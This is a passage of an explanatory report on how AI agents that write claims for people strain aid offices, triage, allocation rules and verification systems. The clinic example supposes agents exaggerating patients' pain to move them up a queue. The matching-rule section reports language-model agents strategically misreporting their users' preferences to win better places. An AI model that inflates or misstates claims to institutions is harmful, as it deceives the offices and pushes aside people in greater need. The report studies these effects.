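| Ben | 7 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Carla | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dev | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ella | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Who gets the places** | Ana and Ben | Ana and Carla | Ben and Carla | Two of Ana, Ben and Carla |

Ben now has a reason to exaggerate in self-defense. If he gets an agent too, the clinic turns away Ana, who needs help most and told the truth. If all five use agents, Ana, Ben and Carla tie at 10 and the clinic can no longer rank them by need. It could draw lots among the three, which would give Ana a one-in-three chance of missing out. She would still be better off than if she were honest while the others exaggerated.

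On a scale with no upper limit, adding four points to everyone's score wouldn't change the order. The harm comes when some people exaggerate more than others and when scores bunch at the top. A yes-or-no test limits the harm. If the clinic could see everyone who scored at least 5, Dev's agent would get him an appointment he didn't need, but nobody would lose theirs.

An agent can change the order without lying, for example by leading with Carla's worst night and mentioning her three good days at the end. It can also make the order more accurate. If Ana habitually plays down her pain and would have scored only 5, an agent that adds four points corrects her place in the ranking. Agents therefore make a ranking better or worse depending on whether they give more help to urgent people who describe their need badly or to people who could wait.

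### Why triage accepts false alarms

Dispatchers have to decide before anyone can examine the patient, but callers have less reason to mislead them than to mislead an aid office. A healthy person gains little from an ambulance, and someone who invents symptoms risks the wrong treatment. Because the caller and the dispatcher mostly want the same outcome, even unverified reports can be informative. The interests of patients and triage staff differ more when the patient wants a same-day appointment for a sore knee and knows which symptoms will get one.

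Triage also treats missing a real emergency as much worse than sending help nobody needs. Suppose failing to send an ambulance to a real emergency is 50 times as bad as sending one unnecessarily. The service should then send one whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. By similar reasoning, the American College of Surgeons has advised trauma systems to miss no more than about 5 percent of seriously injured patients, and to accept in return that 25 to 35 percent of the patients they send to a trauma center will not need one.

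This tolerance depends on having ambulances to spare. If every crew is busy, a needless trip makes someone else wait. If that makes the trip five times as harmful, the threshold rises to 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Exaggeration can also push the share of real emergencies below the threshold. If 10 of 100 calls describing crushing chest pain are real emergencies, the service should respond to all of them even when it is busy. If agents lead another 400 callers to use the same words for minor complaints, only 2 percent of the calls are real emergencies. The busy service can't justify responding to all 500, but it can't tell which 10 are real.

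### Burglar alarms and crash calls

Police departments have had this problem with burglar alarms for decades. A pet, a draft or a forgotten code can set off a sensor, and the alarm company passes the signal to the police. The company charges its customer for monitoring but usually doesn't pay for the patrol car. Rana Sampson's guide for police departments, *False Burglar Alarms* (2007), puts the share of false alarms at 94 to 98 percent. In 2024, Seattle's police chief said that fewer than 4 percent of the previous year's 13,000 alarm calls had involved a confirmed crime.

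Salt Lake City stopped sending officers to unconfirmed burglar alarms in December 2000. Under this policy, known as verified response, a private guard or another witness must find signs of a break-in before the police send officers. The police still respond directly to panic and robbery alarms, which a person normally sets off on purpose. Sampson reports that alarm calls to the city's police fell by about 90 percent in the first nine months.

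*Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (2020), by Erwin Blackstone, Simon Hakim and Brian Meehan, credits the policy with lowering burglary in Salt Lake City. This is limited evidence, since it comes from a single city and other things affect burglary too, but it counts against the worry that burglars would take advantage of the policy and burglary would surge. The police could refuse unconfirmed alarms at fairly low risk because burglary victims usually lose only property, whereas patients would die if an ambulance service waited for a guard to confirm a heart attack.

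Automatic crash calls show that a machine can falsely report a danger to life. In 2022 Apple introduced phones and watches that detect a severe car crash and call emergency services after a short countdown unless the owner cancels. That winter, falls and sudden stops on ski slopes triggered false calls. The Colorado Sun reported that the emergency center in Summit County, which has four ski resorts, received 71 automatic crash notifications in one weekend, none for a real emergency. A fire department in Japan's Nagano ski region counted 134 false calls among the 919 it received over about five weeks, and attributed most of the false ones to the same feature.

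Dispatchers couldn't simply ignore these calls, because the feature also alerted rescuers to real crashes, including one in December 2022 in which a couple's car fell about 300 feet into a canyon near Los Angeles. Nobody had lied in any of these cases, and the skiers often didn't know that their phones had called. An agent that watches a user's health data and asks for help in good faith could create the same burden. Apple could adjust the feature on all the phones through software updates, but an emergency service that receives claims from dozens of different agents couldn't rely on one company to fix the problem.

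### Liver transplants and laboratory values

Doctors who make claims about a patient's need for a transplant are experts with a professional duty to be honest, but they also want their own patient to live. Before 2002, the United States sorted adults waiting for a liver into a few broad categories. Being in intensive care could move a patient up, and the scoring included doctors' judgments of symptoms such as confusion and fluid in the abdomen. Time on the list also counted within a category, which gave doctors a reason to register patients early.

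Some hospitals appear to have taken advantage of this. In 2003 the University of Illinois paid $2 million to settle claims that its hospital had moved liver patients up the transplant list by placing them in intensive care when they did not medically need it. Jason Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010) found that the use of intensive care dropped once it no longer earned priority, and dropped more where several transplant centers competed. The rule change should not have had that effect if all those patients had needed intensive care.

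In February 2002 the country switched to a score called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which runs from 6 to 40. It uses blood tests for bilirubin, creatinine and clotting speed to predict a patient's risk of dying within three months. *Results of the first year of the new liver allocation plan* (Freeman et al., 2004) reports that new registrations fell by 12 percent, with the largest drop among the least sick. Those patients no longer gained much from waiting on the list.

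The MELD score uses blood tests, which a persuasive letter can't change, but it still depends on someone reporting the data honestly. Germany adopted MELD in 2006, and in 2012 investigators found that doctors at several hospitals had submitted false data. Some had reported that patients were on dialysis when they weren't, which raises the score.

Blood tests also miss some urgent cases. A patient with early liver cancer may have nearly normal results while the tumor grows, so the American system grants extra points for cancer. It had to cut those points about a year after the change because they moved cancer patients too far ahead. For less common conditions, doctors submit a written request for an exception, which brings persuasive writing back into the process.

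### When good application letters became cheap

Nobody seems to have measured how AI-written claims affect a ranking by urgency. Hiring offers the best substitute evidence, since an employer filling one job also has to rank people by what they write about themselves.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 small coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250, on Freelancer.com, a website where workers send a short proposal and name a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job, for example by showing that the worker understood the task. A proposal scored zero for tailoring if the worker had pasted nearly the same text elsewhere.

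Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had reason to favor tailored proposals, because the workers who wrote them had spent more time on them and were more likely to finish the job. After language models spread, employers put much less weight on tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would finish. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken less time.

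The average job attracted about 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterward, and each application's chance of success fell by 55 percent. AI may not have caused all of the increase in applications, since the website also gained many new workers during that time.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing the signal alone by removing written proposals from a model of the earlier market. Employers then chose on price and visible characteristics such as reputation, which are weak indicators of ability. Workers in the top fifth for ability won jobs 19 percent less often, and those in the bottom fifth won them 14 percent more often. These figures come from a simulation, not from observed hiring after ChatGPT. The simulation also assumes that written proposals become completely uninformative, so the figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. Employers in the simulation lost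 almost nothing because wages fell by 5 percent, while the able workers they overlooked bore much of the loss.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright tested the effect directly in 2023. They asked 343 people to write job applications or pitches for a new business, both in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't. Each person wrote first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience judged how likely each writer was to have real expertise, knowing whether the writer could have used ChatGPT.

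ChatGPT made the texts better and more alike. The evaluators' errors rose by an estimated 4 to 9 percent, and their demand for costlier evidence, such as a background check, by about 6 to 9 percent. The loss of accuracy is small partly because the evaluators weren't good at the task to begin with. Across the whole experiment, they rated 36 percent of the experts' texts, and 32 percent of everyone else's, as more than 60 percent likely to be by an expert. Counts in the paper imply that their average error would have been smaller if they had answered "fifty-fifty" every time.

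When the writers came from countries where English is not a main language, however, access to ChatGPT made the evaluators more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI can add more to some people's text than to others'. If it adds about the same for experts and novices, or somewhat more for novices, readers find it harder to tell them apart. If it adds much more for experts, readers find it easier. An expert with weak English may know the right technical terms and be able to correct the draft, while a novice with weak English can do neither. An agent that helps Ana describe pain she would have played down has a similar effect.

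In Galdin and Silbert's work on hiring, able workers found it easier to write a good proposal, so the effort of writing helped to identify them. People in the greatest need of aid often find writing harder, so a well-written claim may come from someone whose need is less urgent. Making good writing easier could therefore improve a ranking by need, or at least harm it less than it harms hiring. An aid office also can't use prices to choose among applicants. If it stops trusting their descriptions and can't check them, it has to rank people by something else, such as who applied first.

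Housing for homeless people in North America resembles the hiring case more than most aid does. Many cities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide who gets the few available apartments. It gives single adults up to 17 points, based mostly on their own answers about their health, drug use and time on the street, and people with higher scores get higher priority. Someone who is ashamed of an addiction, or doesn't yet trust the interviewer, may score too low. An agent might help that person disclose more, but it could also tell everyone else which answers earn points.

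### A lottery around the cutoff

If exaggeration is possible but has a cost, drawing lots among some claimants can be better than ranking all of them. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, set out the conditions in a mathematical model. A claimant whose true urgency is t can present a higher score s by paying:

η(s − t)

The Greek letter η (eta) stands for the effort, money or discomfort it takes to exaggerate by one point. Understating takes none of these. The office sees only s, and it wants both to help the most urgent claimants and to leave claimants as well off as possible after accounting for what they spend or endure to exaggerate.

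Suppose people's true urgency is spread evenly from 0 to 10, the office has places for 30 percent of them, a place is worth $1,000 to anyone, and η is $250. The office would like to help everyone at 7 or above. If it set the required score at 7, someone at 6 would pay $250 to reach it. To keep out everyone below 7, the office has to require a score of 11, so that someone just below 7 would have to spend the full $1,000 to reach it. (Scores in the model have no upper limit.) The places then go to the people the office wanted to help, but all of them have to exaggerate to get one.

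Now suppose the office instead gives no chance of a place to people who report 5 or below and guarantees one to people who report 9 or above, with the chance rising by 25 percentage points for each point in between. An extra point is then worth $250 and costs $250, so nobody gains by exaggerating.

| True urgency | Strict ranking: spent on exaggeration | Strict ranking: net gain | Partial lottery: chance of a place | Partial lottery: average gain |
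|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $0 | $0 | 25% | $250 |
| 7 | $1,000 | $0 | 50% | $500 |
| 8 | $750 | $250 | 75% | $750 |
| 9 | $500 | $500 | 100% | $1,000 |
| 10 | $250 | $750 | 100% | $1,000 |

The lottery fills the same number of places, and everyone with an urgency above 5 does better on average, including the most urgent. But about one place in six goes to someone below 7, and the average urgency of those helped drops from 8.5 to about 8.3.

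Li and Qiu prove that when there are many claimants and places for a fixed share of them, the best rule always includes a lottery of this kind around the cutoff, provided the office gives some weight to both of its aims. The lottery may cover a narrower range than in the example, and people just above that range then still exaggerate to be sure of a place. Li and Qiu also show that the best rule completely removes the incentive to exaggerate within the range, rather than only reducing it.

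A lottery also helps when many people compete for a single prize. Li and Qiu find that under strict ranking, a large enough group of competitors together keeps at most about 63 percent of the prize's value, because they spend the rest trying to win. Drawing lots among the few strongest candidates, who are nearly equal, avoids most of that waste.

Dutch medical schools for years used a similar system, a weighted lottery that gave applicants with better school grades better odds. From 1999, those with the highest grades got in automatically.

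The paper doesn't work out what happens when η falls, as it would with AI agents, but one of its conditions allows an inference. Under any workable rule, a claimant's average net gain can rise by no more than η for each extra point of true urgency. When η is $250, the gap in average net gain between the least and most urgent claimants can be as large as the full $1,000. If agents reduce η to $10, the gap can be at most $100. A lottery that gave nobody a reason to exaggerate could then favor the most urgent claimants only slightly, for example by giving someone at 10 a 35 percent chance and someone at 0 a 25 percent chance.

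In theory, the office could keep a strict ranking by requiring so much exaggeration that it became expensive again. At $10 a point, the required score would have to be 100 points above the true cutoff. But the scale stops at 10, so nobody could spend more than $100 on exaggerating. If exaggeration becomes nearly free and nothing can be checked, the office can do little better than an ordinary lottery.

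Two of the model's assumptions limit how far this applies. The first is that everyone has the same η, whereas in the clinic example some callers had agents and others didn't. Li and Qiu leave open whether a lottery is still best when people differ in how easily they can misrepresent themselves. The second is that a place is worth the same to every claimant. That may be roughly true of a cash grant, but an ambulance is worth far more to someone having a heart attack than to someone with a sprained ankle. Drawing lots makes much more sense for grants or housing than for emergency calls, where a small loss of accuracy could cause a death.

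### Rules that give agents no reason to misreport

Some allocation rules make honesty the best strategy even when lying carries no penalty. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tests whether language models acting for people report honestly under such rules. Five agents each submitted a ranking of five places, described as jobs, high schools or nurseries. Each agent knew the rule and everyone's true preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find any lie that would benefit it.

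The rules varied in whether applicants could gain by lying. Under the Boston rule, which Boston once used to assign school places, each school first accepts applicants who listed it first, and those decisions are final. A family that lists a popular school first and fails to get in may find its second choice already full, so it can do better by pretending to prefer a safer school. Deferred acceptance removes this problem by making early decisions provisional. A family rejected by its favorite school can still displace someone at its next choice, so it loses nothing by listing its favorite first. Random serial dictatorship is simpler than both. It takes applicants in random order and gives each the best place left on their list.

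The agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often misreported under the Boston rule, and many got better places as a result. Under random serial dictatorship, 99 to 100 percent of their lists were truthful. Under deferred acceptance, an average of 95 percent were truthful in two of the five sets of preferences tested, compared with about 55 percent for people in an earlier experiment with the same preferences. People often misreport under such rules because they don't understand or trust them. The agents seemed to recognize the rules, since they sometimes named the rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, though the instructions mentioned neither.

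The agents' honesty didn't always match the theory. Under a rule called top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect swap their priorities at different schools, lying can't help either. Yet truth-telling rates for agents running on Gemini were mostly only 70 to 90 percent. Under a modified form of deferred acceptance that a clever applicant can sometimes exploit, agents were truthful in 87 percent of cases, and those that lied often ended up worse off. Agents were also slightly less truthful when the places were jobs than when they were schools or nurseries. Hoshino and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its extended reasoning turned off, so a model that reasons for longer might find more of the lies that help.

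These results suggest that an office can influence agents' honesty through its rules as well as through appeals or prohibitions, which have had mixed success with language models. But the agents in this experiment reported their users' preferences, which vary. One family may prefer the nursery near home and another the one near work, so a rule can reward both for answering honestly. When reporting urgency, nearly everyone wants the same thing, to be seen sooner. If reporting a higher score always gets people a place sooner, and no check or burden limits what they can report, they gain by exaggerating.

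An office can still use such a rule for part of the decision. A housing agency could let applicants list the apartments they like and assign the apartments by random serial dictatorship, and the applicants' agents would have no reason to misstate those preferences. But if the agency instead set the order by how desperate applicants say they are, the agents could still exaggerate that desperation, even while reporting the preferences truthfully.

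## What can replace the unverified claim

An office doesn't have to rely on a claimant's account when someone else has already recorded the fact. The best evidence of how much difference this makes comes from taxation, because people report some of their income themselves, while employers and banks report the rest.

### Records held by employers and banks

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Inspectors thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, randomly chosen people in both groups got a letter threatening an audit.

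People evaded tax on almost none of the income that an employer, bank or other third party had reported, but on a substantial share of the income they reported themselves. The 2010 working paper of the same name, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, puts the evasion rates at 0.3 and 37 percent. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income, so people hid only about 2 percent of income overall. The letters led people to declare more of the income they reported themselves, but made no difference to the rest.

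NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary of the working paper, attributes the low overall rate more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat. This is a good reason not to rely on the honesty people showed in the die-roll experiments. Someone who reports a die roll honestly may still leave out the cash from a weekend job. However, the experiment randomized audits and letters, not who reported the income, so part of the gap may come from differences between employees and the self-employed. Audits also miss some hidden cash, which would make the true gap larger.

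Third-party reports deter cheating because a computer can compare every tax return with them. A person who hides a wage will almost certainly be caught, even if inspectors audit few people. In the earlier deterrence example, 400,000 claims overwhelmed an office that could do 10,000 audits. If the office could match every claim against a reliable record, the extra claims would barely change the chance of detection.

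Data matching needs legal permission, a shared identifier such as a Social Security number, and an up-to-date record. British employers report wages to the tax office each payday, but American employers report them to the states each quarter, so a job that ended last week may still look current.

An AI agent can't use persuasion to change the wage shown in a payroll system, but a fraud ring can register a sham employer, report wages for invented workers and then claim unemployment benefits for them. Third-party reports are most reliable when the third party has its own reason to be accurate, as an employer does when it deducts wages from its taxable profit.

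### Britain's bank checks

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks earnings against tax-office data but has relied on claimants to report their savings and time abroad (DWP factsheet, 2025). The DWP issued its first Eligibility Verification Notice on October 26, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?*. These notices order banks to search their customers' accounts for signs that someone is getting the wrong amount of benefit.

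Under DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026), DWP may not give the bank any claimants' names. Instead, the bank looks for accounts that receive universal credit (the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes), Pension Credit or Employment and Support Allowance, and for other accounts that the same person holds. It then checks these accounts against the criteria in the notice, which might include savings above £16,000, the normal limit for universal credit, or a long period of use abroad.

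For each match, the bank sends the account details, the holder's name and date of birth, and how the account met the criteria, such as the dates it was used abroad. It may not send statements, transaction details, or sensitive information such as the holder's ethnicity or political opinions. It sends nothing about accounts that don't match.

DWP aims to act on the information promptly, for example by trying to contact the claimant within a month. By then it has already been paying the claimant, so the check limits an overpayment but doesn't prevent it. The government had also planned to let officials see the savings of people still applying for universal credit. According to Lynch (2026), in *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped*, it has now dropped that plan. If so, Britain will continue to pay many new claimants before checking what they say about their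 savings.

DWP expects the measure to save £1.2 billion by 2030/31, according to *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*. It also estimates that fraud and error in universal credit and Pension Credit due to undeclared savings and time abroad cost £1.5 billion in 2025–26 alone. If the £1.2 billion is a five-year total, the measure would recover about a sixth of the losses at that rate. The share is low partly because DWP is starting gradually, testing the measure with a few banks first.

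The check can also miss savings split between banks, because each bank searches only its own records. A person with £10,000 at the bank that receives her benefit and £10,000 at another would probably not show up at either. Accounts outside the United Kingdom are exempt. An AI agent could explain these gaps to anyone who asked. DWP declined to name the first bank in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026), partly because operational details could help fraudsters get around the check. But many overpayments come from people who forgot to report a change or misunderstood the rules. They have no reason to move their money, and an early check can keep their debts small.

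DWP says that it will not decide anyone's entitlement on the bank's information alone, and that its staff will always make the decision. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that the bill did not contain this promise, and that the promise did not cover suspending payments during an investigation. The law requires officials to consider everything they hold on a claimant before they suspend a payment. But it doesn't require them to ask the claimant first, according to Sullivan's article for the Child Poverty Action Group, *Benefits and banks*. Claimants cannot appeal a suspension. They can only ask DWP to reconsider or go to court for a judicial review.

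A claimant can have a large balance without breaking the benefit rules, because the rules ignore certain compensation payments and some people hold money in trust for a relative. Sullivan notes that the code covers ignored payments but not money held for someone else. The search can also pick up landlords and people who manage a claimant's benefits. DWP says it will destroy their information. If DWP takes no action on a match, the account holder may never learn that the bank reported the account.

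Even a fairly accurate check produces many false alarms when few people have broken the rule. Suppose 300 of 10,000 claimants have undeclared savings above the limit. The banks report 270 of them, along with 5 percent of the other 9,700, or 485 people. Nearly two-thirds of the 755 people reported would have done nothing wrong.

Other critics reject the search itself. CPAG's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill Briefing for MPs* (2025) argues that it puts low-income families under surveillance simply because they receive benefits. Politicians of several parties shared these concerns, and the House of Lords passed three amendments to add safeguards, according to Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE's *Joint Briefing on Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025). An independent reviewer will report to Parliament every year on whether the measure works and follows the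 rules. Sullivan points out that the reviewer won't assess DWP's ordinary procedures for reviewing and suspending claims, where a false alarm would do harm.

### When automated checks were wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used accurate records to calculate false debts. The government compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the annual income in their tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each two-week period, but the scheme often divided the annual figure evenly across the year.

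Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 every two weeks for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she was on benefits. The averaging method spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 every two weeks, so she appeared to have hidden that amount in each period she was on benefits. People in her position then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

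In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission later heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Before the scheme, staff looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year and often contacted employers to settle them. Automation raised this to as many as 20,000 a week, largely by leaving the people who received the notices to contact employers themselves.

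Michigan's unemployment agency automatically accused people of fraud using MiDAS, a system that started in October 2013. MiDAS looked for conflicts between claims and employers' records, then sent claimants questionnaires, often through online accounts they had stopped checking once their benefits ended. It could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

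The state later reviewed the fraud findings issued through August 2015. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85 percent were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, of which 44 percent were wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap between the error rates doesn't measure how much they helped. But the 44 percent error rate is a reason for caution about any system whose main safeguard is that a person makes the decision. Michigan refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

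More frequent data does not remove the problem. Universal credit uses monthly wage data. When payday fell on a weekend and employers paid a day or two early, some workers appeared to have two salaries in one month and none in the next. Four single mothers challenged this, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that DWP had acted irrationally by not making an exception for such cases.

False accusations like these make cheap checks harder to justify. Suppose the $5 automatic search from the earlier example also leads the office to accuse 1 in 100 genuine claimants of fraud, and each accusation does $10,000 of harm. The expected harm to a genuine claimant rises from $20 to $120, and the break-even rate rises from 2.7 to about 12 percent, almost as high as with a slow check. A cheap search therefore justifies checking first only if the office also pays someone to correct the mistakes. AI agents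 could reduce the harm a little by finding a questionnaire and answering it before the deadline.

### Documents that are hard to forge

When no agency holds a record, claimants can supply their own evidence. But payslips, rent receipts and doctors' notes have become much easier to fake, because an image model can produce one from a short description. AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims, told the Financial Times in 2025 that AI-made receipts made up about 14 percent of the fraudulent documents it saw that September, compared with none a year earlier. The company benefits if the problem looks serious, and its figure covers employees' expenses, not aid claims.

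An office can use AI to look for forgeries. Schmitz and colleagues report that Brazil does this with medical certificates. Detectors rely on flaws that the next image model may not leave. They can also mistake honest people's documents for forgeries, because a photograph of a crumpled payslip may look stranger than a forged one.

Checking where the document came from is safer than checking how it looks. Suppose the cook's payroll company issues her payslip with a digital signature. The company's software computes the signature from the payslip's contents and a secret key that only the company holds. The office can check the signature with a matching public key. If the cook, her agent or anyone else changed $600 to $900, the check would fail. A better image model wouldn't help a forger, who would still need the secret key.

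A digital signature shows who issued a document and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true. The European Union's Covid certificates had signed codes that anyone could check with a phone, but in 2021 valid certificates appeared in the name of Adolf Hitler, apparently because someone had misused access to an issuing system. Digitally signed medical certificates in Brazil would stop people from copying a doctor's stamp, but not a doctor from selling certificates.

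The system for checking signed payslips can take years to build, even though each check takes seconds. Large employers and hospitals might join quickly. A landlord who rents out one room probably never will, so his tenant would have only a paper receipt, which the office trusts less than before. The office can phone issuers like him or give them a simple way to confirm a document. Schmitz and colleagues report that South Korea did something similar for AI-assisted lawsuits by introducing a service that checks whether case numbers are genuine.

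### Fees, limits and appointments

Offices under pressure can also make claiming harder. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had responded explicitly in 56 percent of 84 cases of suspected agentic flooding. Governments added friction, such as fees or access limits, in 14 cases (17 percent) and redesigned the service, always in small ways, in 13 (15 percent). They introduced AI tools in 21 cases (25 percent), mostly for one step of the work, such as sorting public comments.

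Friction is the quickest response because it mostly uses what is already in place. An office that has a payment page can charge a fee, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. A full redesign requires money, cooperation between agencies and often a new law. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect governments to fall back on friction once a surge has begun, even where a redesign would serve people better.

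A fee is also the least equal response. In the earlier example of invented students, a fraudster whose claims succeeded 5 percent of the time could expect $50 per claim. A $60 fee would make his claims unprofitable, but it would also keep out a family with $20 left, even if the family was sure to receive $1,000. Many jurisdictions don't allow fees for welfare applications. A fee also wouldn't deter someone who makes one exaggerated claim and expects it to succeed.

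Limits on the number of claims per person are fairer, since most honest people claim only once, but they depend on checking identity. Puzzles meant to tell people from software no longer do so reliably. In-person appointments are harder for an agent to get around, because a fraudster with 2,000 stolen names would need 2,000 visits. But appointments can also keep out people who qualify, as the closures of Social Security offices did.

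Delaying claims to check them can also achieve little. In April 2025, the Social Security Administration began placing a three-day hold on benefit claims made by phone while it looked for fraud. Nextgov/FCW reported from an internal document that the agency had found only two probable frauds in more than 110,000 claims, and that its processing of retirement claims had slowed by 25 percent. The prospect of a check may have deterred some fraudsters, who wouldn't appear in that count. The agency soon dropped the delay for most claims.

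AI tools don't shut anyone out in advance, and they can handle far more claims than staff can. An office could use one to summarize a long letter or to find 200 claims that share a bank account. But a tool that reads only the claim can't confirm that the cook's restaurant flooded, so the office still needs a record, a document or a visit.

### Asking less of the claim

If a program pays people automatically from existing records, they don't have to submit a claim that an agent could write. In 2020, Congress gave most American adults $1,200 each, and the tax agency used recent tax returns to decide who should get it. The first payments arrived about two weeks after the law passed. People whose income was too low to require a tax return were the hardest to reach. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, estimated that 12 million of them could miss out unless they filed a form.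 The returns were also a year or two old, so they couldn't show who had just lost a job.

Another option is to pay everyone the same amount and recover it later from those who didn't need it. In 2024, Britain restricted its Winter Fuel Payment, which helps pensioners pay for heating, to those who received certain benefits for people on low incomes. Many poor pensioners had never claimed those benefits, so they lost the payment too. The following year, the government restored the payment for all pensioners in England and Wales, but it now recovers the money through the tax system from anyone with an income above £35,000. Pensioners don't have to show that they are poor, and they gain nothing by exaggerating their need.

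On the street where 60 of 100 households qualify for help with heating, paying every household $300 would cost $30,000 up front instead of $18,000. The tax office would then have to recover $12,000 from the other 40. This works well when the condition is annual income, which the tax office already records, but badly when the condition is a flooded kitchen. It also requires recipients to be real people who will file a tax return or have tax taken from their pay.

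Checking claims after payment can fail when the claimant is invented, as American health insurance subsidies show. People who buy insurance through an official marketplace estimate their income for the coming year, and the government pays a monthly tax credit to their insurer. The household's tax return later shows whether the amount was right, but an invented person never files one. Government auditors applied for 2025 coverage for 20 fictitious people, and 18 of them still had subsidized insurance that September.

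Congress has since tightened both stages. A 2025 law removed the limits on how much lower-income households must repay, starting with credits for 2026, and from 2028 it requires marketplaces to verify eligibility before paying credits. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Treasury, IRS Propose Rules to Hinder Premium Tax Credit Fraud* that the Treasury and the IRS proposed rules in October 2026 meant to ensure that only people who qualify receive the subsidies. Stricter repayment can also hurt honest people. A driver with irregular earnings who underestimates her income in good faith may owe thousands of dollars the next spring, and that risk may lead her to go without insurance.

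An office can also pay a small sum at once and the rest after a check. Take the $1,000 payment from the break-even example, with a $40 check that did $100 of harm to each genuine claimant and recovery of a tenth of wrong payments. Suppose the office pays $200 immediately and holds back $800, and that the early money reduces the harm from $100 to $30. If a share q of claims is false, the average cost per claim is:

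40 + 180q + 30(1 − q) = 70 + 150q

At a false-claim rate of 14 percent, staged payment costs $91, compared with $126 for either paying everything first or checking everything first. It is the cheapest of the three when between about 9 and 28 percent of claims are false. It suits an office that doesn't know its false-claim rate, because it avoids the worst losses of the other two. Accepting the cook's own word for three weeks works in much the same way. The first payment still needs a quick identity check.

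It is hard to decide how large the first payment should be. If it is too small to buy groceries or a night in a motel, the claimant still suffers most of the harm of waiting. If it is large, little of the money is left for later checks to protect.

### Claims with no good substitute

Some facts, most clearly pain, leave no record that an office could check, however much it spends. A scan can show a worn disc in someone's back, but *Systematic Literature Review of Imaging Features of Spinal Degeneration in Asymptomatic Populations* (Brinjikji et al., 2015) found that among people without back pain, 37 percent of 20-year-olds and 96 percent of 80-year-olds had disc degeneration. A doctor can judge whether a patient's account fits the examination, but has to start from that account.

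Sudden losses are hard to verify because nobody keeps a record of the food in a family's freezer or the cash in a drawer that burned. An office can sometimes rely on a record of the event instead of individual claims. After a widespread power outage, American states can get federal permission to replace part of a month's food stamps automatically for everyone in the affected area, so households don't each have to sign a statement about spoiled food. Some of those households will have kept their power, and someone just outside the area may have lost everything in her freezer. This approach also doesn't work for a loss that affects only one family.

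Informal income is hard to verify because the office usually needs proof that a person earned little. Records can show that a street vendor received money, but she may also have received money that no one recorded. During the pandemic, Togo used mobile phone activity to estimate who was poor, and paid them by phone. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Emily Aiken, Suzanne Bellue and colleagues (2022) found that this method missed 4 to 21 percent fewer of the poor than choosing people by where they lived would have. They also estimated that it missed 9 to 35 percent more than a full register of households would have, though Togo had no such register. The method left out people without phones, and if such a program became permanent, people could learn which calling patterns look poor and use software to imitate them.

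| What the person claims | Best available substitute | How soon it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages from a regular employer | Payroll or tax records | Seconds, if the records are current | Misses cash pay and can be fooled by sham employers |
| Savings below a limit | Bank records | Weeks, often after payment | Misses money held elsewhere and flags money held for others |
| Rent owed | A signed document, or confirmation by the landlord | Minutes to days | Leaves out informal tenants |
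| Damage to a home | An inspection | Days to weeks | Slow when thousands claim at once |
| Low income over the past year | Automatic payment, or a flat payment taxed back later | Days to weeks | Misses people outside the tax system and recent changes |
| Loss of a regular job last week | A small payment, then the employer's confirmation | Days for the first part | Attracts invented claimants unless identity is checked |
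| Spoiled food or lost cash | None for one household; payment by area after a large disaster | Days | Pays some who lost nothing and misses isolated losses |
| Little or no informal income | None that is reliable | Not applicable | Missing records don't prove missing income |
| Severe pain | None | Not applicable | An examination still depends on what the patient says |
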